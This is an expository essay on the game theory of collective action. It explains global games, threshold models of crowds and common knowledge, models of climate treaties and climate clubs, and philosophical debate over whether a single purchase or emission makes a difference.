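In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason why careful reasoners might end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. They dropped the assumption that everybody knows the payoffs exactly and gave each player a slightly different, slightly inaccurate estimate. They called the result a global game. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains it with two players who each decide whether to invest. The state of the economy is a number θ. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests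 too and θ − 1 if not, and a player who stays out gets 0. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is better. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both players invest and one in which both stay out.

Now suppose that Anna and Ben do not see θ. Each has a private estimate of it, typically off by about 0.1, and no other information about θ.

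1. If Anna's estimate is below 0, she stays out, because she expects to lose even if Ben invests.
2. Ben knows this. If his own estimate is 0.1, he sees a 24% chance that Anna's is below 0, so investing is worth at most 0.1 − 0.24 to him, and he stays out. The same reasoning keeps him out at any estimate up to about 0.15.
3. Anna knows that Ben stays out below 0.15, which keeps her out below about 0.25. That keeps Ben out below 0.31, which keeps Anna out below 0.36, and the limit goes on rising towards 0.5.
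4. From the other end, a player whose estimate is above 1 invests. This makes investing worthwhile above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down towards 0.5.

The only plan left is to invest if one's estimate is above 0.5 and otherwise stay out. More accurate estimates make each step smaller, but however small the errors, the steps lead to 0.5, which is also where investing becomes risk-dominant. When θ is between 0 and 0.5, Anna and Ben would both gain if both invested, but with accurate estimates they almost always stay out.

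The cutoff stays at 0.5 with any number of players if an investor gets θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. Players can find it without the long chain of reasoning. Each estimates θ, treats every possible share of the others investing as equally likely, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. Morris and Shin prove that this rule gives the equilibrium in a wide class of games.

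The same rule gives a much worse result in the village with two effort levels. In a group of N, the number of others who choose high effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1, so the chance that all of them do is 1/N. High effort is the better choice only if a/N is greater than b. If b is half of a, a pair is on the borderline and any larger group chooses low effort. If b is a tenth of a, groups of up to nine choose high effort. So size by itself hurts coordination when one person's low effort can spoil the result, but not when each extra participant adds a proportionate benefit.

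Global games also help explain how a safeguard can work without anyone using it. In Morris and Shin's model of a currency crisis, speculators can force a government to give up a fixed exchange rate if enough of them sell at once, and larger reserves raise the number who must sell. When the speculators' estimates are very accurate, larger reserves make a collapse less likely almost entirely because each speculator expects fewer others to attack. Other safeguards backfire, such as collateral in their model of lending. Each lender either renews a loan to a project or takes the collateral, and the project fails if too many leave. More valuable collateral protects lenders who leave, so they leave more readily and the project fails under a wider range of economic conditions. Deposit insurance avoids this problem because it protects depositors who stay.

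The prediction of a single outcome holds only when people rely mainly on private information. Suppose that everyone also sees a public forecast of θ, and that the forecast and the private estimates each have a typical error of about 0.8. A player whose combined estimate is 0.5 will invest if the forecast was 0.7 and stay out if it was 0.3. Her own view of the economy is the same in both cases, but she can infer from an optimistic forecast that the others are optimistic too. If both errors fall below about a third, some forecasts again allow several equilibria. A central bank can therefore move a market by stating something traders already know, and where public information is good, expectations may once more decide which outcome a group reaches.

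### One person's threshold

In these games people choose at the same time, but often they can wait and see how many others go first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. His main example was a riot, where joining gets safer as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, votes, the spread of birth control through a village and people walking out of a dull lecture.

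Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else joins in. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

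In general, if r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The outcome can therefore jump when the thresholds change only slightly. Suppose that the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the riot stops at about 4% of the crowd. If it is 13 points, everyone joins. The average person is no keener in the second crowd, but it has a few more people with very low thresholds to set things off.

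Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. A public that does nothing about a problem may have almost the same preferences as one that acts. In his model, a few people can also have a large effect, but only if there are enough of them to meet the next person's threshold. If one person acts and everyone else will join only after at least ten people have, nobody follows.

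Greater benefits do not necessarily get a movement started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, model a costly protection, such as an epidemic surveillance network, that works only once enough members take part. If nobody else is taking part, a newcomer pays the cost and gets no protection, so making the network more effective gives her no more reason to join. Once enough people have joined, the protection can last. In the model, the protection, full cooperation and no cooperation can all be stable, and the starting mix of behaviour determines which one the group reaches.

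### Announcements, turns and pledges

In Hans Christian Andersen's tale, every townsman can see that the emperor has no clothes, but none knows whether the others do. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, borrow the example from the psychologist Steven Pinker to distinguish shared knowledge, which each person has privately, from common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The child who shouts the truth tells the townsfolk nothing new about the emperor, but afterwards each of them knows that the others know.

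This matters in a stag hunt because Anna's choice depends on what she expects Ben to do, and his depends on what he expects of her. Suppose each has read in private that a stag is in the forest. Anna does not know whether Ben has read it, so she may expect him to hunt hare. If she finds out that he has, she may still wonder whether he knows that she has. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. On Lewis's account, people do not have to work through an endless series of such thoughts, which no mind could do. It is enough that an event is evident to all, that anyone who notices it can tell that the others have noticed it too, and that it points everyone to the same conclusion. A public announcement can meet these conditions. The political scientist Michael Chwe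 argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that a ceremony can too, as can a commercial during a televised final, where each viewer knows that millions of others are watching.

A large group without a central announcer has to build this understanding through many separate conversations, which Ye and colleagues simulated. Simulated people pass on one of several rival pieces of information, and the speaker may or may not notice the listener's reply. With many rival pieces, the population tends to split into clusters that each take something different for granted, especially when speakers usually notice the replies. If speakers often miss the replies and take silence for agreement, the common understanding collapses altogether. Ye and colleagues suspect that online conversation is particularly likely to break it up, though they base this on simulations, not observed conversations.

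Talk is less useful when people have a reason to mislead. In Morris and Shin's investment game, Anna and Ben can reach the efficient result by telling each other their estimates, provided that neither gains from the other's investment while staying out. If a player who stays out does gain, each wants to persuade the other to invest, even when planning to stay out, and fully honest talk can no longer produce the efficient result. Countries face the same problem with climate change, since each benefits from the others' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own.

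In a stag hunt, players can coordinate without talking if they choose in turn, though this doesn't work on the lake. Once Ben sees Anna take up her post, he does better by joining her, so she can safely go first. Choosing in turn helps less in a big group whose result depends on its weakest link. If 100 villagers choose in turn and each has a 5% chance of choosing low effort, high effort is worthwhile only for a villager with 13 or fewer people still to choose.

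A conditional pledge removes that risk. Suppose the households are asked to sign a pledge in which each promises high effort only if every household signs. A household that signs loses nothing if another refuses, and if all sign, none gains by breaking its promise. Each fisher would gain by breaking a similar pledge, so someone would have to enforce it. Information, a visible first move or a public promise may be enough in a coordination game, but in a social dilemma something must also change the payoffs or punish those who defect.

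### Which game is climate change?

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, examined all 144 games in which two powers each choose to abate or pollute and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. They kept the 25 in which both powers prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and each suffers from the other's pollution.

| Type of game | Number | Where it settles |
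|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 8 | Both abate |
| Prisoner's dilemma and two relatives | 3 | Both pollute |
| Coordination game | 1 | Both abate, or both pollute |
| Chicken and four relatives | 5 | One abates and the other pollutes, unless both play safe |
| "Unhappy" games | 6 | One abates and the other pollutes |
| Cycle | 2 | No stable outcome |

The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game differ only in which outcome a country likes best. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would most like to pollute while its rival abates, whereas in the coordination game it would most like both to abate. In either game, its worst outcome is to abate while its rival pollutes, and its second worst is for both to pollute.

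DeCanio and Fremstad argue that whether climate negotiations are a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on how dangerous climate change is. If it threatens civilisation, they say, no government can gain enough from polluting alone to make up for the risk, so the coordination game is the right description. They add that the largest emitters' individual choices matter. In 2009 the United States produced 18% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy and China 25%, enough for either to disrupt the climate eventually if it carried on as usual. With many countries, the rest would find it worthwhile to cut emissions once a critical number had done so, but if fewer did, countries would drift towards polluting.

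They rule out the "no conflict" games because twenty years of negotiation had produced so little. But slow progress fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game stuck in its bad equilibrium, so it cannot distinguish between them. The ranking then depends mainly on a reading of climate science and on treating each government as a single decision-maker. A reply in the same journal, *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly*, asked whether such simplified games can give reliable policy advice.

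Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, used payoffs instead of rankings and showed that a catastrophe's severity alone does not ensure that countries will avoid it. In his model, every unit of abatement slows gradual warming for everyone, the cost of abating rises with the square of the amount, and all countries suffer an extra loss if total abatement falls short of a danger point. In one example, 20 equal countries must abate 600 units in total, or 30 each, to avoid the danger point. A country that cuts its abatement from 30 units to 1 saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in slower warming, so it is 420.5 better off before counting the catastrophe. If each country would lose more than 420.5 from the catastrophe, none gains by cutting its abatement while the others do their part, so avoiding the danger point is a Nash equilibrium. If each would lose between 50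 and 420.5, avoiding it is still best for all, but each country gains by cutting its own abatement, which makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma.

Even when the threatened catastrophe is terrible, countries can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If the others each abate 1 unit, a country would have to abate 581 units to avert disaster alone, at a cost of almost 169,000. But the countries agree on which equilibrium is better, and Barrett shows that a treaty can bring them all to it, because a country that left would be worse off.

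All this assumes that everyone knows where the danger point is. Suppose instead that it could lie anywhere between 400 and 800 units with equal probability, and that the catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. If the danger point were known to be 600, a loss of that size would be more than enough to keep each country at 30. Now a country that cuts its abatement from 30 to 3.5 raises the chance of catastrophe by only 6.6 percentage points. That costs it 66 on average but saves it about 417. Every country can make the same calculation, so abatement collapses.

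Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, because risk-neutral countries can act on the average loss. Laboratory groups behaved much as this reasoning implies in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. For the real climate, Barrett cites an estimate that one critical level of carbon dioxide lies between 350 and 550 parts per million, and he thinks much of that uncertainty cannot be reduced. This weakens DeCanio and Fremstad's hope that better knowledge of the danger would be enough. Their argument holds best for the few emitters so large that their choices noticeably change the odds of catastrophe. For the other countries, climate change looks more like a social dilemma.

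The payoffs can change, however. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Treaties on technical standards can work similarly, since a country gains by adopting the equipment its trading partners use. DeCanio and Fremstad suggest sharing the results of joint research only among members. Each of these measures lowers the number of countries that must join before the rest find it worthwhile to join too, but some countries must first agree to set up the measure.

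## Theory: why the institution is itself hard to build

Rules can make cooperation worthwhile for people who would otherwise hold back, but creating and enforcing them invites second-order free riding. Everyone who wants the public good gains from the rule whether or not they helped to create and enforce it, so the rule is itself a public good.

### Who pays for the rule?

Olson thought large groups could provide public goods by using selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalize those who don't. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, objects that Olson's own argument rules this out. If self-interested people in a large group never pay for a public good, they won't pay for the incentives either. Nugent, in *Institutions and Economic Development*, makes the same objection to government orders, price changes and social norms, because these also require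 collective action.

The hundred-person game illustrates the gap. Suppose that Anna can get another member to give his full 120 cents by nagging him. The group as a whole gains up to 360 cents, but Anna gains at most 4.8 cents. If the effort costs her 10 cents, she leaves it to somebody else, and so does everyone.

A group member gains by nagging another to contribute if the effort costs her only 3 cents, although she would lose 115.2 cents by giving 120 cents herself. So people may be more willing to enforce a rule than to follow it. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in contributing, and suggested that hypocrisy may help to start collective action. In Heckathorn's models, as Oliver describes them, some members press others to contribute while holding back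 themselves, until there is enough pressure to make everyone contribute.

Pressure can also work against the public good. In Heckathorn's models, an outside authority punishes a whole group if any member breaks a rule, and the members sometimes pressure one another to comply and sometimes to resist. Competition for rewards can also have this effect. In the simulations in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006), one member's success can come at another's expense, and under some conditions members then develop norms that discourage contributing.

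### What each way out takes for granted

An association can pay for its lobbying by selling its members something else, such as insurance or magazines, as Olson thought the big American lobbies did. But a rival firm that sold the same things without paying for any lobbying could charge less. Nugent reports this objection, which implies that the association needs an advantage its rivals can't copy, such as a legal privilege.

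Olson also suggested dividing a large group into branches small enough for members to notice who contributes. If a union has 10,000 members in 100 branches, its national office has to persuade 100 branches instead of 10,000 people. This assumes that the branches have local reasons to exist and can commit their members' money. Even then, the branches can free-ride on one another.

Nugent, following the political scientist Russell Hardin, defines political entrepreneurs as people who work for a group's benefit because it advances their own careers. He adds that large, scattered groups, which Olson considered the hardest to organise, may attract such people most. But political entrepreneurship depends on careers worth pursuing, such as elected offices or paid posts, which usually require some existing institutions.

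All these methods are easier where a state exists, because it can tax everyone to pay for inspectors and its courts can enforce contracts. Even communities that manage their own resources may depend on a state. The fishing cooperative that Ostrom studied at Alanya, Turkey, got its authority from national legislation.

People can fail to form a state even when all of them would benefit from one. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that everyone is better off under a ruler strong enough to keep the peace than in a war of all against all, so each person has a reason to support such a ruler. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some possible rulers suit some people better than others, and fighting over the choice can leave them with no state at all. Hobbes's answer was a ruler with undivided and unlimited power. Most political scientists reject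 this answer, partly because people fight harder to control a power that has no limits.

### Treaties among 200 countries

No government has authority over states, so any country may refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw from it. A treaty therefore has to make its members want to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined such treaties in two models and concluded that they can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a simpler version that adds treaties to the linear public goods game.

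Suppose there are 200 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. Whatever the others do, a country that cuts ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had not. If all 200 cut, each gains 200 × 0.3 − 1 = 59.

Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then do what is best for them as a group and keep their word. Outsiders do what is best for themselves, so they never cut.

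1. With three members, each cut brings the members 0.9 in total and costs 1, so they do not cut.
2. With four members, each cut brings them 1.2, so they all cut. Each member gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, and each outsider gains 1.2.
3. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and everyone gets nothing. The member would lose 0.2, so it stays.
4. If a fifth country joins, it gets 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 instead of 1.2, so it stays out.

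Four countries therefore form the stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In general, its size is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of a cut to the benefit each country gets from it. In the next table, that benefit is lower and the cost is still 1.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Countries in the stable coalition | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per country if all cut | Share of the possible gain achieved |
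|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 59 | 2% |
| 0.06 | 17 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 11 | 8.5% |
| 0.00502 | 200 | 0.004 | none outside | 0.004 | 100% |

More countries join a treaty when they have less to gain from cooperating. All 200 countries join only when full cooperation would gain each about half a percent of what it spends. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain the least cooperation where the world needs it most.

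A country stays in the coalition only if the others would stop cutting emissions when it left, and they would stop only if continuing without it left them worse off than doing nothing. Members of a stable coalition therefore barely break even. A coalition of all 200 countries would be unstable, because if one left, the other 199 would still gain 58.7 each by continuing to cut, and the country that left would get 59.7 instead of 59.

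A treaty that takes effect only if every country signs does not remove the difficulty. The households in the dyke game could use such a pledge because one refusal makes high effort pointless. But if one country refused to sign the treaty, the other 199 would do better to write a new one without it, and the country that refused would know this.

A country is better off not cutting, whatever the others do, but it is better off joining if exactly three others have joined. Each country would still rather be one of the 196 outsiders, and the model doesn't determine which four join.

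The model assumes that countries always honour their treaties, so a good record of compliance is not evidence against its result. Barrett argues that leaving is the most harmful thing a member can do, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can easily deter smaller breaches. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), he adds that free riding can persist even in a treaty that everybody joins, because members may agree on targets too weak to tempt anyone to leave.

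### Punishments that the punishers would rather call off

Under the folk theorem, patient countries can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cutting emissions for good if anyone cheats. Barrett argues that they would not carry out this threat, because once a country had cheated, all of them would be better off forgiving it and starting again.

He therefore looks for punishments that the other countries would want to carry out. Suppose a country that pollutes for one round must then cut for a round while the others pollute. Each of the others gets 0.3 from the offender's cut in that round. If they instead forgave the offender and every country cut, each would get 0.2 with four countries in total, 0.5 with five, and 59 with 200. They prefer to punish when there are four countries and to forgive when there are five, so full cooperation is possible among four but not among five, the same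 limit as in the treaty model.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A penalty taken from outside climate policy could avoid this problem. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, accepts that treaties without penalties do little. In his simplest model, ten equal countries acting alone set carbon prices at 10% of the best level, and treaties between pairs of countries raise them only to 20%.

Members of Nordhaus's proposed club must use a tax or tradable permits to keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, such as $25 a ton of carbon dioxide. They must also charge a uniform percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The European Union's border charge instead depends on the carbon emitted in making certain goods. Nordhaus rejected carbon-based duties for the club because they cover too few emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity,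 so such duties would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

In his main example, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a $25 target and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

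Much of the change comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains as a member by charging tariffs on countries outside the club. That gain disappears as the club grows, but a country outside a large club faces tariffs almost everywhere. Nordhaus estimates that if the United States were the only country outside, even a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it saves by not joining.

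The tariff also avoids second-order free riding. A small tariff lowers the price a large importer pays foreign sellers, and in Nordhaus's model this gain outweighs the importer's loss from reduced trade. Members therefore gain by imposing the penalty, whereas punishers in Barrett's model usually lose.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with four target prices and 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. Membership stabilized in 38 of the 44 combinations, and in the other six it kept shifting among a few similar groups.

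| Target price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 9% or 18% | Full membership with tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90% of the possible gain with tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariffs |

The club fails at a $100 target carbon price because abatement costs rise steeply with the target, while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same. With medium tariffs, so many regions leave that the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was about $25, but he noted estimates as high as $100, and at that level a small tariff isn't enough.

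His results also depend on outsiders not retaliating. If they did, the first country to join would face retaliation from nearly all its trading partners. Nordhaus wants to amend international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, but countries that expect to stay outside the club would have to accept the amendment. He finds that every region, including those that stay out, would prefer a club with modest carbon prices and tariffs to no club, because it would benefit from the members' emissions cuts.

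Countries would still disagree about the price, much as Hobbes's subjects disagree about the ruler. If damage is $25 a ton, South Africa would do best with a price of $9, China with $14, the United States with $28 and the European Union with $38. Nordhaus leaves open how they would settle on one price and who would start the club. He also warns that the tariffs could damage the world trading system, and calls his results an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal.

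In a 2000 article, Barrett is more doubtful about trade penalties. They can harm the countries that impose them. Producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, so climate penalties would also have to cover far more trade than those in the ozone treaty.

### Paying others to join

Members could also pay outsiders to cut. In the example with 200 countries, an outsider that cuts loses 0.7, while its cut brings the four members 1.2 in total, so they could cover its loss and still gain. If the four could bind themselves never to leave, they would gain by paying all 196 outsiders. Each member would pay 34.3 and end up with 24.7 instead of 0.2.

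But a member that left the paying group would be about 34 better off. The other three would still find it worthwhile to pay the rest, since each cut would bring them 0.9 for a payment of 0.7. Barrett therefore argues that payments alone hardly increase what a treaty can sustain, and he criticises economists who assume that countries can promise not to withdraw. With payments, the problem becomes getting rich countries to pay instead of getting poor countries to cut. He does think payments can make trade penalties fairer to poor countries.

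Nordhaus also objects that agreements on how to divide the gains from cooperation are unstable. Suppose that three regions gain 300 from cooperating, any two can set the terms, and they first agree on 100 each. Two of them can then propose 110, 110 and 80, and a new pair can overturn that division. Nordhaus therefore prefers a single carbon price, which leaves less to divide, though he would exempt the poorest countries.

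### Cheaper technology

If the cost of cutting in the example fell below 0.3, every country would cut without a treaty. But a smaller fall can reduce the number of cuts. At a cost of 0.35, cutting is worthwhile for a coalition of just two countries, so the stable coalition shrinks from four to two and half as many countries cut. Real countries differ in their costs and benefits, so they would not all switch at once, but the example suggests that new technology helps most when it makes cutting worthwhile for a country acting alone.

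The outcome also improves if each country's cuts make the next country's cheaper, for instance through experience with new equipment. Cutting then becomes more attractive as others cut, and Barrett notes that if this effect is strong enough, the problem stops being a prisoner's dilemma and can become a coordination game.

### Does the small coalition follow from special assumptions?

Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, criticise economists for drawing general conclusions from a few convenient formulas. They cite work by Karp and Leo Simon showing that other assumptions about costs can reverse the pessimistic result. In one of their own examples, the cost of cutting emissions by x is proportional to x^γ. With γ = 2, doubling the cut quadruples the cost, and the stable coalition has three members. As γ approaches 1, the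 coalition grows until it includes every country. Barrett's inverse relationship is therefore not general, since in this example the size of the coalition does not depend on how harmful emissions are, and the gain from cooperation does not steadily fall as the coalition grows.

This formula still tends to give small coalitions. If γ is 1.1, so that doubling the cut costs 2.14 times as much, the stable coalition has five members. Even if γ is 1.01, it has only 22.

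A more powerful objection is to Barrett's assumption that when a country refuses to join, the others go ahead without it. In Kováč and Schmidt (2019), *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, the other countries can postpone the treaty and try again in the next round. Suppose that all 200 countries in the linear example expect to sign a lasting treaty, and one holds out. The other 199 can sign now and get 58.7 each in every round, or wait a round and get 59 each from then on. They will wait if their discount factor δ is above about 0.995. Holding out would then lose the country a round's gains for nothing, so it signs at once. For a treaty of 20 countries, the threshold is only 0.94.

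The threat to wait is credible because the other countries prefer waiting, so Barrett's objection to punishments doesn't apply. But in this example, a large group must be very patient for the threat to work. It also works only if everyone expects the missing country to come back and if the treaty binds its members once they sign.

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, countries can abandon any agreement and negotiate again, and chance decides which countries join the next one. The members of a four-country treaty have a strong incentive to reopen it. If the next treaty also has four members, each country has a 98% chance of being outside it and receiving a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0.2. The members of a large treaty will keep it if they think another large one is unlikely to follow soon. If they were sure one would, they would leave in the hope of being outsiders next time. But if countries had no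 hope of a large treaty, they would settle for a medium-sized one. A large treaty can therefore emerge after several failures, provided that countries are patient and believe that success is possible but difficult. Karp and Sakamoto call this belief "sober optimism", and they warn that pessimism about treaties can be self-fulfilling.

Lost investment can also penalize countries that refuse to join a treaty. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* studies treaties that limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short treaty because they expect it back soon. Countries invest little during a short treaty because those with more clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts at the next negotiation. That prospect discourages countries from staying out, so a treaty that leaves investment unregulated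 can attract more members than one that regulates both emissions and investment. The model still has several equilibria with coalitions of different sizes, so countries must settle on a larger one.

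## Argument: whether one person's action makes a difference

In the models so far, every contribution helps somebody, and the players hold back because most of the benefit goes to others. But many people believe that cutting their own emissions would benefit nobody. If they are right, even a person who cares about strangers as much as about herself has no climate reason to drive less.

### A Sunday drive

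In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) imagined driving a gas-guzzling car on a fine Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considered the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concluded that none does.

His main claim is that the drive harms nobody. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive could not cause it unless very many other people also emitted. He accepts that an act can do harm even when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If five people are pushing an occupied car over a cliff and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in still harms the passenger. But he puts this down to the sixth person's intention and to how unusual the act is, and a Sunday driver neither intends climate change nor does anything unusual. He compares the driver to someone who empties a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

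Sinnott-Armstrong still thought people should not ignore climate change. He argued that if a bridge is unsafe, the government should repair it, and a citizen's duty is to press the government to do so, not to fill in one of the cracks. Similarly, he thought it better to enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law against such drives than to stay at home and take no part in politics.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit had already listed several mistakes that people make about such cases. Two of them are ignoring tiny chances of very large effects and ignoring effects too small for anyone to notice, even when they fall on a huge number of people. Parfit also thought an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects that principle. Suppose people at an airport are talking so loudly that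 some passengers miss their flights. He sees nothing wrong with talking loudly too if the noise will be just as harmful without him. Few arguments could change either side's mind about that principle, but Parfit's point about small chances depends on facts and arithmetic.

### Chickens in lots of 25

Kagan (2011) used the example of a butcher's counter to calculate the effect of one purchase. He was defending consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong, and he assumed that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the buyer's pleasure in eating it.

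In Kagan's example, a butcher does not notice one sale, but he orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. A customer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer and die, an average of one chicken per purchase. Kagan notes that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether the customer was the 25th.

| Chickens sold today | Crates ordered | Crates if one customer had not bought |
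|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2 | 2 |
| 74 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 |

When the total is 67, nobody's purchase changes the butcher's order, including the 50th customer's, because without him the next customer would have been the 50th. When the total is 75, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of the customers had not bought. A customer who has no idea what the total will be should treat all 25 possible remainders as equally likely, so the chance that their purchase changes the order is still 1 in 25.

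The size of the crate does not change the result of the calculation. If the supplier calls the farm only after 40 butchers have each ordered a crate, the chance falls to 1 in 1,000, but the number of chickens rises to 1,000. The argument does depend on the customer not knowing how many other people will buy. Kagan imagines a caller who proves to her that exactly 66 others will buy chickens today. She then knows that her purchase will change nothing, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, leaving aside the example she sets.

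### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that customers usually know enough to put their chances of making a difference far below Kagan's figure. He imagined Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement every month. Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers and the rest to a neighbour, who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 to customers, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase. Given Richard's sales record, the real chance is almost zero.

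Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Some of it spoils or goes into pet food at every stage between the farm and the shop, and he argues that this slack absorbs the effect of a single purchase. Ranchers also tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a tiny change in price hardly affects the size of a herd.

Slack defeats Kagan's argument only where sellers throw away the surplus and do not adjust the next order. Suppose that the butcher always keeps ten spare chickens in the fridge and counts them when he orders. Each sale still brings the next order closer, so the chance that a given purchase triggers an order remains 1 in 25. Richard's shirts, by contrast, fall apart within a month, and he then prints the same number again however many he sold.

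Hedden makes three further replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. First, slack moves the points at which production changes further apart without removing them, so a purchase is less likely to change production but usually has a larger effect if it does. Second, ranchers may keep the same herd this year, but lower profits can lead some to leave the business and discourage others from entering it. Third, nobody knows how close the world's chicken producers are to their next change of output, whereas Budolfson's customer knows all about Richard. Hedden concedes that Budolfson would be right if producers kept sales far from any point at which output would change, but thinks this unlikely in a market with many independent producers and fluctuating sales. Norcross, an earlier defender of Kagan's kind of argument, also holds that more complicated supply chains do not defeat it.

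The argument works even if the average effect is less than one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, as Hedden finds plausible, an average effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated much larger effects. Each pound of chicken that people give up lowers production by about 0.76 pounds, and each pound of beef by about 0.68, according to their calculations. The figures are below one because lower demand reduces the price, and other people then buy more. They are based on how whole markets respond to price, so they do not measure the effect of one purchase, but they are strong evidence that production responds to demand.

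### Harm without a sharp line

Kagan's method works only if there is some point at which one more act makes things worse. He adapts a case from Parfit, about torturers, that seems to have no such point. A victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each held by a different person. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to tell whether it is on, yet all thousand together cause terrible pain. If no switch makes the pain worse, each person's chance of doing harm is zero.

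Kagan argues that a thousand switches cannot together cause agony if no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" after turning on each switch. With no switches on, he answers no. If he can never feel a difference between one setting and the next, he must give the same answer every time, so he will still say no with all thousand on. But he is then in agony, so at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

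The philosopher Julia Nefsky objected that Kagan's argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains are a heap. Few people conclude that some particular grain made the heap. "In pain" may be vague in the same way. So may a fish stock's ability to recover, in which case no single extra fish caught need destroy it.

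Hedden answers that one state can be slightly more painful than another even if the victim cannot tell them apart, just as two rods can differ in length by less than anyone can measure. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, so some switch must add to the pain. The puzzle about heaps concerns whether a word applies, and a switch can make the pain worse without settling whether "painful" applies. Chappell (2021) argues similarly in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* that although words like "healthy" are vague, the number of fish that survive is not.

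Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply that every case of collective harm has a threshold, although he thinks that Kagan's argument for such thresholds has serious shortcomings. On one of these theories, for example, a precise number of grains makes a heap, but nobody can know what that number is.

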